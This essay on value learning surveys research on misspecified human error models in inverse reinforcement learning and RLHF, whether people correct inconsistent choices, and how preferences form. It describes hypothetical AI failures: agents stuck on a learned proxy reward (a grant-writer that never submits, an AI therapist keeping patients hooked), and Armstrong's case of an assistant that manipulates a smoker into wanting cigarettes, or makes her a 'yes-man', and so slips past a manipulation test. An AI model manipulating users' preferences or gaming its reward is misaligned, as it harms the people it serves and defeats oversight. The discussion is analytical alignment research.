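Suppose Alice is choosing between two flats, and also between two pension funds. In both cases the better option is worth 2 more to her than the other. She chooses flats carefully, with β = 2, and pension funds carelessly, with β = 0.5. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds that she picks the better option are β times the gap, which makes 4 for the flats and 1 for the funds. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will take these log-odds to be the gaps themselves:

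| Choice | True gap | Her β | How often she picks the better option | Inferred gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flats | 2 | 2 | 98% | 4 |
| Pension funds | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

The learner has correctly identified the better flat and the better fund. If an assistant can get her both, the mistake about β does no harm. But suppose the assistant has time for only one task. It could move her savings to the better fund, which is certain to work, or bid for the better flat, which has a 30% chance of success. It values the bid at 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the fund at 1, so it bids. The bid is really worth 0.6 to her, and the fund is worth 2. Watching her make more choices wouldn't help, because the learner's estimates settle on 4 and 1.

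If Alice had made both choices with β = 2, the learner would have inferred a gap of 4 for each. Both would be too large, but the assistant would have weighed them correctly against each other. The harm comes from Alice taking more care over one topic than the other. Such differences are probably common, since people who use their time sensibly think harder about some choices than others.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

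In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes about human behaviour an algorithm can make and still infer the right preferences. They assume the algorithm has unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy exactly. The algorithm then picks a reward function that would produce this policy under its model of human error. Skalse and Abate compare that reward function with the true one by two standards. The strict standard requires both to rank all possible policies in the same order, while the looser one only requires them to agree on which policies are best.

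By the strict standard, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β. The theorem assumes that a person has one β for everything they do, so it doesn't apply to Alice, who has two. She values the better flat with the worse fund as much as the worse flat with the better fund, but the learner ranks the first combination well above the second.

By the looser standard, noisy rationality tolerates much more error. It identifies the best policies for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. Alice meets this condition on both topics, but a smoker who wants to quit and usually lights up does not. A model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no mistakes by either standard, so allowing for noise is an improvement.

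However, the looser guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner watched the person. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies once the effects of actions change. Alice's assistant faced this problem because she had chosen a flat and a fund separately, while it had to trade one off against the other. People want assistants partly to do things they can't do themselves, so this will happen often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis and argues that some of the results should hold for much wider classes of error model.

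### When small mistakes become large ones

An observer can also be wrong about how patient a person is. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models can't guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer's discount rate is even slightly wrong. They presumed that a nearly correct rate would still lead to similar preferences, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that the preferences might not be similar.

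The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. If the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one can be about 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what a person's actions do. Discount rates are hard to get exactly right, since published estimates for people vary widely.

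For example, suppose Alice doesn't care whether she visits a certain room. An observer who thinks she values each step at 98% of the one before could explain her indifference by assuming a reward of 980 for entering the room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, which cancel because 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. If she values each step at 99% of the one before, an assistant that uses this reward and penalty with the correct discount rate will count each visit as a loss of 990 − 980 = 10. If the reward and penalty were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel for the observer, but the assistant would count a loss of 10,000 and might put avoiding the room above everything she does care about.

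No sensible observer would prefer this explanation to the simpler one that she is indifferent to the room. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case and note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid it. It is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true one. For instance, a loan has the same structure as the payments for the room.

Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly opposite reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour under noisy rationality, or any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. If β times tea's reward minus coffee's is 0.01, Alice picks tea 50.25% of the time, and if it is −0.01, 49.75% of the time. An observer whose figures are off by half a percentage point could get her preference backwards. The mistake hardly matters if she doesn't mind which she drinks, but she would also choose this way if she minded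 a great deal and paid almost no attention.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether they like high or low numbers. The person is noisily rational, except that if the parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number from a tiny interval, which happens to contain the one number the observer sees. If that number is close to 1, the observer concludes that the person likes high numbers when they like low ones. The interval can be so narrow that the observer's model of the person's errors is almost perfect overall. Hong and colleagues point out that such cases are unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to coincide with the data.

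They then look for conditions under which small errors stay small. The main one, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c depends on how strongly the evidence from each choice favours one reward over its neighbours. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people should give better estimates of what they want.

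When c is small, the error in the inferred gap can be large even if the divergence is small. If the gap between the flats is 2, a model with β = 1 predicts that Alice will pick the better one 88% of the time, but she actually picks it 98% of the time. The divergence is only about 0.07, yet the inferred gap is twice the true one. When someone already picks an option nearly every time, making it even better barely changes their choices, so it is hard to infer the size of the gap from those choices.

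Hong and colleagues apply their bound to a wrong discount rate and find that the error shrinks to zero as the observer's rate approaches the true one. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's apparently opposite result because the two papers make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that only one setting of the unknown parameters fits the data best, which excludes cases like the room with cancelling payments. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the second assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two functions can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. The bound is also very loose. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of 400.

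The experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism in simple settings. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who cared too much about the near future, and found that the inferred reward was more accurate when the model of the person was more accurate. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Estimates of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers modelled them more accurately.

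In each of these experiments, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved their model of the players by blending in more and more of a policy trained on the players' own moves, so the model was certain to approach that policy. A rough error model is probably enough for a learner that only has to estimate a few numbers within a fixed account of what matters to someone, but it may not be enough for a learner that has to discover what matters to them.

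### Biases that reveal preferences

Noisy choices can show how much better one option is than another, which perfect choices can't. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that systematic biases can be informative too. In one of their examples, a driver on a busy road who plans far ahead behaves the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who wants to go fast starts to pass on the right, while one who doesn't mind stays in lane. An observer can therefore learn more about how much the short-sighted driver cares about speed, provided the observer knows that the driver is short-sighted.

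Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. They generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. The simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control, and an observer inferred their reward function from up to 30 of their actions. When the observer knew the exact bias, every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses allowed better inferences at some strength than perfect rationality did. Optimism at a particular strength gave the best results.

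When the observer wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored each inference by −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that starts with all 64 reward functions equally likely and learns nothing scores ln 64, or about 4.2. If it instead becomes confident in a wrong function and gives the true one a probability of 0.1%, it scores 6.9.

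Chan and colleagues found evidence that an observer who assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for researchers who model particular biases, but each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet.

### Learning the error model from data

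If nobody knows which biases a person has, an algorithm might learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, as people often do. An observer who attributed the missed deadline to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

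Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make this planner behave as the person did. Because of the impossibility theorem, such a method needs an assumption beyond the data, and they tried two. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks where they knew what the person wanted. In the other, they initially assumed that the person planned almost perfectly, then trained the planner and inferred the rewards together.

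Both versions also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Alice would violate this assumption if the algorithm treated choosing a flat and choosing a pension fund as similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around small maps. Some gave in to nearby temptations, as Alice did at the donut shop, some took detours to avoid them, and others misjudged risks or looked only a few steps ahead. Learning a person's bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network could only approximate planning, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. A conventional planning algorithm with a slightly wrong error model did better. They concluded that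 researchers would need a compromise between learning from data and using what is already known about human biases.

This result partly reflects the planning networks available in 2019. Laidlaw and colleagues later built a Minecraft assistant using a similar compromise between planning and imitation, but they knew which house each player was trying to build. Nobody has a comparable specification for most of what people want, so it is less clear where an assistant for everyday life would get its practice tasks.

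### The error model inside human feedback

Developers who train language models on human feedback also rely on an error model, though they seldom describe it that way. Lambert observes that the literature on this kind of training rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, even though learning a reward model is closely related to it. The usual data are comparisons, in which a person called a labeller sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard formula for these choices, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is

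P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score the reward model gives each answer. This is noisy rationality with two options and β fixed at 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If labellers prefer A to B 88% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 2 points higher.

The remaining 12% might be slips, or they might come from people who prefer B. The formula doesn't distinguish a minority with different tastes from a majority that is sometimes careless.

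Alice's problem with flats and pensions can arise here too. Suppose labellers consider rudeness and factual errors equally bad. They notice rudeness at once, but checking facts takes time, so their choices about factual errors are less reliable. If the two values of β match Alice's, the reward model will score rudeness as four times as bad as a factual error, and the language model will learn to risk getting facts wrong to avoid sounding rude. Lambert adds that labellers' preferences can shift over a long series of examples, while the method treats each comparison as independent.

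### What labellers are judging

When an AI system's task has many steps, labellers may compare short clips of its behaviour. The standard method scores each clip by the rewards earned within it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Knox and colleagues that people judge the quality of the decisions. Under this regret-based model, a labeller scores an action by its advantage, which is the reward the system would earn by taking that action and then acting perfectly, minus the reward it would earn by acting perfectly from the start. The best action scores 0, and every worse one scores below 0.

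Dandekar and colleagues think labellers also consider how well the system is likely to act afterwards. In one of their examples, a robot can take a safe step, which leads to an outcome worth 0, or a risky step, after which it must choose between an outcome worth +10 and one worth −10. Each clip shows only the first step. If the labeller expects the robot to choose badly 60% of the time, the risky step is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The three models make different predictions:

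| What the labeller considers | Safe step | Risky step | Preferred clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rewards in the clip | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| What follows if the robot acts perfectly | 0 | 10 | Risky |
| What follows if the robot chooses badly 60% of the time | 0 | −2 | Safe |

So a preference for the safe clip need not mean that the labeller is timid or mistaken. Dandekar and colleagues concluded that rational labellers should usually judge actions by what the system could achieve after training on their labels, not by what a perfect system could do. The same preference can then be a mistake when training one robot and correct when training a clumsier one. The labeller's choices alone would not show which robot they had in mind.

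In a simulation, a robot had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When it executed its moves perfectly, labels from a simulated person who expected this led to an average return of 7.9, while labels from one who expected it to act at random half the time led to 3.5. When the robot did act at random half the time, labels from the person who expected this led to −7.4, and labels from the one who expected perfect execution led to −8.5. Accurate expectations gave the best result at three of the four noise levels tested, but their advantage was small when the robot often acted at random.

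Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs. Before comparing clips of a simulated car, some participants watched it drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw no video. They all then compared the same 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Participants who had watched the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had watched good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary labelling could differ. A developer could reduce the problem with little effort by showing labellers how the current system behaves.

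### Means and ends

People also choose things for what they lead to. Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that an assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second. In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is how good it is in itself, and its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. The paper shows that confusing the two even slightly can produce the worst possible behaviour.

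Their example has three states, which we can picture as an AI applying for research grants. Each day the AI waits is worth 0 and has a 1% chance of bringing a call for applications. The AI then spends a day writing, which is worth −1, and wins a grant worth 100 before it returns to waiting. Each grant takes 102 days on average, so the best policy earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a day. The AI could also keep writing and never submit, which would earn −1 a day.

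Since a writing day is so close to a grant, its value is about 97 higher than that of a waiting day. Now suppose the AI learns a reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value. Writing then scores

0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 ≈ 1.9

Winning a grant still scores about 100, but the AI can win one only every 102 days, so the full cycle scores about 1 a day. Writing for ever scores 1.9 a day, so the AI never submits an application. According to Marklund and colleagues, such failures can occur when the real goal is hard to revisit and some step towards it is easy to repeat.

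The standard method of learning from comparisons can cause this confusion. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the value function in place of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

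Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with Atari games that had a similar outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An AI trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. It might keep encouraging a patient to resist the habit for a minute at a time, because each small success earns a reward and a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem covers only the three-state example. The risk is probably smaller when people compare a chatbot's finished poems than when they judge an agent partway through a long project.

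The regret-based model offers one solution. If an AI learns the advantage of each action and treats it as a reward, it will still behave optimally, because the best action always scores 0 and no other action scores more. However, Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues got poor results when their AI learned only an approximation of the advantage. An error that raises the score of one repeatable action above 0 could make an AI repeat that action forever.

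*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes another remedy, which is to include value in the model of how people choose and learn both reward and value from the comparisons. The AI could then optimise the reward alone. This error model is better, but it still assumes that people add up rewards and value in a particular way. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult. In the grant example, a mixture with only 3% value stopped the AI from ever submitting an application.

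## Whether people correct their choices and keep their preferences

The view that people are weak agents predicts how they will respond to help. If the smoker really wants to quit, she should recognise her midnight cigarette as a mistake once somebody points it out, and a good assistant should change what she does without changing her wish to quit. Economists have tested whether people recognise such mistakes, mostly with gambles, because the axioms of rational choice define exactly when a set of choices is inconsistent.

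### Savage, Allais and the sure-thing principle

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais used a lunch break to put two problems to Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice under uncertainty became the standard one. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount, Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. The problems looked like this, with smaller prizes and a draw from 100 tickets:

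| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 1, safe gamble | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Problem 1, risky gamble | £0 | £2,500 | £500 |
| Problem 2, safe gamble | £500 | £500 | £0 |
| Problem 2, risky gamble | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |

Savage took the safe gamble in Problem 1 and the risky one in Problem 2. Under what he called the sure-thing principle, a person should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever gamble she takes. Tickets 12 to 100 do so in both problems, and without them the problems are identical. If £0 has a utility of 0, the safe choice in Problem 1 implies

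0.11 × U(£500) > 0.10 × U(£2,500)

and the risky choice in Problem 2 implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both.

Savage thought it over, reversed his choice in Problem 2, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais considered the original pattern of choices reasonable. One argument for his view is that drawing ticket 1 may hurt more in Problem 1, where the person has turned down a guaranteed £500, than in Problem 2, where she would probably have won nothing anyway.

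Slovic and Tversky (1974) ran an experiment on this dispute. Subjects who violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, the others read Allais's argument for violating it, and everyone then chose again. Violating it remained the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the experiment had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical choices.

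Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 subjects and real money. Before reading any arguments, 60 of them broke the principle. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of these to follow it. But of the 87 who had followed it at first, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument, and two others broke the principle in the opposite way. The total who broke it went from 60 to 61.

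The arguments did change which violations people made. At first, violations were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one (risky in Problem 1, safe in Problem 2). Nobody has a good argument for the opposite pattern, and most people who had shown it gave it up. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. The people who gave up the opposite pattern behaved as weak agents should when there is no good argument for their choices. Where there was a case for both sides, the arguments moved people in both directions.

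### Rules that people chose for themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with rules they had accepted themselves rather than with an experimenter's argument, which can make people feel that they ought to agree. They showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms as simple diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, a subject could let the experimenters apply the rule to a later choice for her or make that choice herself. Any of these decisions could determine what she earned.

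The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries that tended to expose violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

To find out whether subjects would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as "If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A." Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. However, subjects who accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it in 30% of cases, and those who didn't accept it broke it in 24%, which is not a significant difference.

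In 47% of the 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. The rates varied a great deal:

| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same options return | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
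| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't reverse your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
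| Dominance | Prefer a lottery with better chances of the higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The average depends heavily on dominance, which accounts for 194 of the violations. If each axiom counted equally, people would have changed their choices in about 57% of cases.

People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to keep a choice for themselves, they accepted more rules, had more conflicts to resolve, and left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

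A change of choice isn't always a correction either. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence and its opposite. People who had accepted a rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whichever of the two rules it was. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. One of several possible explanations for this correlation is that some people were deferring to a rule on the screen.

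Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and compared each axiom with its opposite. People corrected violations of the axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. The correction rate was 21% for the axiom and 7% for its opposite, so the effect was still present but much smaller than in the laboratory. Many of the online participants may not have been paying close attention, since 51% of them accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory.

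Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it. They also suggest that independence is hard to understand, so people may not see that they have broken it. These explanations conflict, because someone has to understand a rule to reject it. The lack of a significant result for consistency is even less informative, since the laboratory data contained only seven violations of its opposite.

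### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the opposite rules had made the real axioms look good by comparison, so they left them out. They also let everyone revise their choices, including people who had never accepted the axiom, and showed half of the issue that a bare list of prizes hides: what each lottery would pay on the same draw. One of their problems was:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
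| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but A offers a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A is better by the dominance axiom. A pays €9.78 on average, compared with €9.42 for B. But if the last column comes up, someone who took A gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated lottery. Giving up an average of 36 cents to avoid that regret isn't obviously a mistake.

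Herweg and colleagues called a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person later changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They called it intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Of the roughly half of subjects they could classify, 52% intentionally broke at least one axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 24% never broke any. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for all four axioms except dominance.

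Both sets of researchers picked lotteries that would tempt people to break axioms, and Herweg and colleagues picked ones likely to cause regret. So neither the 47% nor the 70% is an estimate of how often everyday inconsistencies are mistakes. But together, the experiments show that a learner can't treat every inconsistency as an error, or every one as a preference.

### What a revision can prove

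When someone sees her choices side by side, changes one and is satisfied, this is good evidence that she now prefers the new choice. It also gives a value learner her own judgement about what counts as a mistake, which it could not get by watching her. In the studies that Herweg and colleagues review, people who reconsider their choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility, even without being taught the axioms.

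But violating an axiom doesn't show which choice to correct, as Dietrich and colleagues point out. The diner who goes in circles between salad, soup and a donut has this problem. So did Savage, who could have satisfied his axiom just as well by keeping his choice in Problem 2 and taking the risky gamble in Problem 1.

Dietrich and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Broome, who doubts that believing a rule to be rational is enough to let a person reason her way to following it. They argue that Savage avoided this difficulty because he reasoned about the gambles themselves rather than from the claim that rationality required him to obey the axiom. They accept that he corrected an error by his own standards, but deny that this allows an economist to work out what other people would correct, which the theory of an inner rational agent requires.

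Revising a choice also can't prove that the new preference was there all along. After changing his mind, Savage said he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. He may have uncovered a preference that his first reaction had obscured, or formed a new one by thinking about the tickets, and his later choices would be the same either way.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

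Much of the evidence that people form preferences on the spot comes from asking them the same question in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) is an early study of one such effect, in which people put a higher price on one of two gambles but choose the other.

Suppose someone chooses a 90% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £80, but values the first bet at £7 and the second at £9. If she starts with the second bet, she will swap it for the first, sell the first for £7, and buy back the second for £9. She ends up with the bet she started with and £2 less. An assistant that learned from her choice would get her the first bet, and one that learned from her prices would get her the second. Collecting more choices and prices of the same kind would make each assistant more confident in its own answer.

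Wording can have a large effect too. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme.

Random numbers can also influence what people will pay, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in the experiment with social security numbers. An AI that asks its user "Would you pay more than £40 for this?" could accidentally have the same influence, because the £40 may act as an anchor.

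Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review this evidence and add that answering a question about a preference can change that preference. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the one they chose more and the one they rejected less. This happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A value learner that asks a user which of two unfamiliar holidays she prefers may therefore help create the preference it records. If it then asks her again to check, her second answer isn't independent evidence.

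These effects are strongest when people have little to base a choice on. A change of wording won't reverse a strong aversion, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary urges, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to broad values such as security and benevolence, which are relatively persistent. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest version of the weak-agent view, in which people have fairly stable values but no settled ranking of most particular options. It is harder to reconcile with the view that people have a complete reward function, which an observer could recover by removing the noise.

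### An AI that gains by changing its user

If preferences can change, an AI tasked with satisfying them can succeed either by changing the world to fit them or by changing the preferences themselves. Armstrong makes this argument in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He writes that one way in which humans aren't agents is that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give them almost any values.

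He supposes that the AI's reward is a sum over possible goals u, counting only those that the person agrees to:

R = Σ A(u) × u

where A(u) is 1 if she agrees that the AI should maximise u, and 0 if she doesn't. This looks respectful, because the AI earns nothing from a goal she rejects. But if the AI can influence what she agrees to, it will do best by getting her to accept whichever goal is easiest to score highly on.

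Suppose an AI receives a reward of 6 a week for helping the smoker quit, which is difficult. If she were content to smoke, it could receive 10 a week by keeping her supplied with cigarettes. Persuading her to be content takes a week, during which the AI receives no reward.

| Weeks the AI takes into account | Help her quit | Persuade her, then supply her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
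| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 90 |

An AI that looks three or more weeks ahead will persuade her to keep smoking. It will do this even if its model of what she wants now is correct, and by the end she will agree that it is serving her well. An AI that looks only one week ahead has no reason to persuade her, but it also has no reason to begin any treatment that is unpleasant for a week and helps for years.

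The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the developers halve the utility function for contented smoking, so that keeping her supplied earns 5 a week. If the AI can't influence her, this changes nothing, since it still helps her quit if she wants to and supplies her if she doesn't. If it can influence her, persuading her earns 45 over ten weeks instead of 90, and helping her quit is better. Under noisy rationality, choices don't reveal the scale of a person's utilities, so the AI can't tell from the smoker's behaviour which scale is right.

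Armstrong hoped to use this sensitivity to detect manipulation. If small changes in the AI's reward would lead it to give a person different values, those values come from the AI. In the example, developers could compare the two scales and see that the AI would turn her into a contented smoker under one but not the other.

He then found a case in which the test fails. The AI might make her a "yes-man" who agrees to anything it suggests, and then suggest whatever goal is easiest. It would have a reason to do this under a wide range of reward functions, so changing the scale would not change the kind of person it produced, and the test would not reveal the problem.

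A natural repair is to use the preferences she would have had without the AI's influence. Armstrong mentions this idea but says it isn't clear how to define those preferences. The evidence on constructed preferences makes this harder. If she has no preference between two treatments until someone explains them, there may be no fact about which she would have preferred without an explanation. Using the preferences she had when she bought the assistant would avoid its influence, but the assistant would then ignore anything she learned later, including from her doctor.

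An AI wouldn't need the drugs or brain surgery that Armstrong describes to affect preferences that are still forming. An assistant that decides which options its user sees, in what order and in what words already controls several things that change people's answers in experiments. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. Even simple software can therefore change how people treat each other, though this result doesn't show whether it changed what they wanted or only gave them better opportunities to cooperate.

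### Help that improves a judgement without replacing it

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should control how AI systems influence preferences over time instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. They want any change in a person's preferences to be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation. The change should also leave the person more capable, and the person should endorse it on reflection. They accept some kinds of influence, such as schools' attempts to teach fairness and public health campaigns that try to make people want to stop smoking.

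Endorsement after the event can't be enough, because the yes-man would endorse whatever had happened to him. A more informative test is whether the person would have agreed beforehand to the method of persuasion, knowing how it works. The smoker might agree in advance to hear from a doctor but not to receive a month of messages about how glamorous she looks with a cigarette. She can judge these methods without knowing what she will want afterwards, though her judgement may still depend on how the assistant describes them.

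In value learning, the error model therefore has to include how people are asked for their preferences. Developers have to decide whether to trust choices or prices, and first reactions or revised ones, and they can't settle this by collecting more data. They could at least ask in several ways. If the answers agree, the preference is probably stable enough to act on. If not, an assistant could leave the options open instead of averaging the answers into a preference the person never expressed.

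Whether help improves a person's judgement or replaces it matters even more in amplification, because the AI learns from whatever the person concludes with help. In Osnabrück, the researchers decided which argument each person read, and more than a third of the people who read Allais's argument switched to his pattern. In amplification, AI assistants would have much of the control over which arguments a person reads. Even HCH, in which the helpers are copies of the same person, could reach different conclusions depending on which considerations the copies raised first.

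In a companion experiment to the Osnabrück study, some people read only the argument against their own choice, while others read the arguments on both sides. This made no difference to whether they switched, so those who read only one side don't seem to have simply followed the advice they were given. But people who hear both sides may still disagree, and what an AI learned from their conclusions would depend on whose conclusions it was trained on.

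An amplified process may be able to sort revisions by how well they withstand opposing arguments. If a planner changes her mind because she finds she added up the costs wrongly, even the best argument for her old total won't persuade her to return to it. If she changes her mind about how much weight to give future passengers, a good opposing argument might change it back. The process could test for this by giving the opposing argument to the same person later, or to another copy of her. A conclusion that holds whichever argument comes first is more likely to be a correction, while one that depends on the order may be a preference the process has just created.

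Nielsen and Rehbeck's method suggests a simple way to help with conflicts of this second kind. An assistant could show the smoker her breakfast promise beside her midnight order and let her change either one, both or neither, with no option preselected. It would add no argument, so it would have little opportunity to replace her judgement. It would still have to decide whether to show them at breakfast or at midnight, and if it showed them every night, she might soon stop reading them.

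## Whether weaker judges can supervise stronger systems

Training an AI on assisted human judgement relies on two claims. The first is that a person gives better verdicts with AI help than alone. The second is that an AI trained on those verdicts gets better at the task, not just at persuading the judge. Researchers can test these claims only on questions that somebody can already answer, such as competition maths or the plot of a story the judge hasn't read, by comparing the judge's verdicts with the known answers.

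The judge may be a person or a small AI model. Models cost much less, so they supply most of the data. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. But trials with model judges are evidence about human supervision only if the models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

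### Debates with human judges

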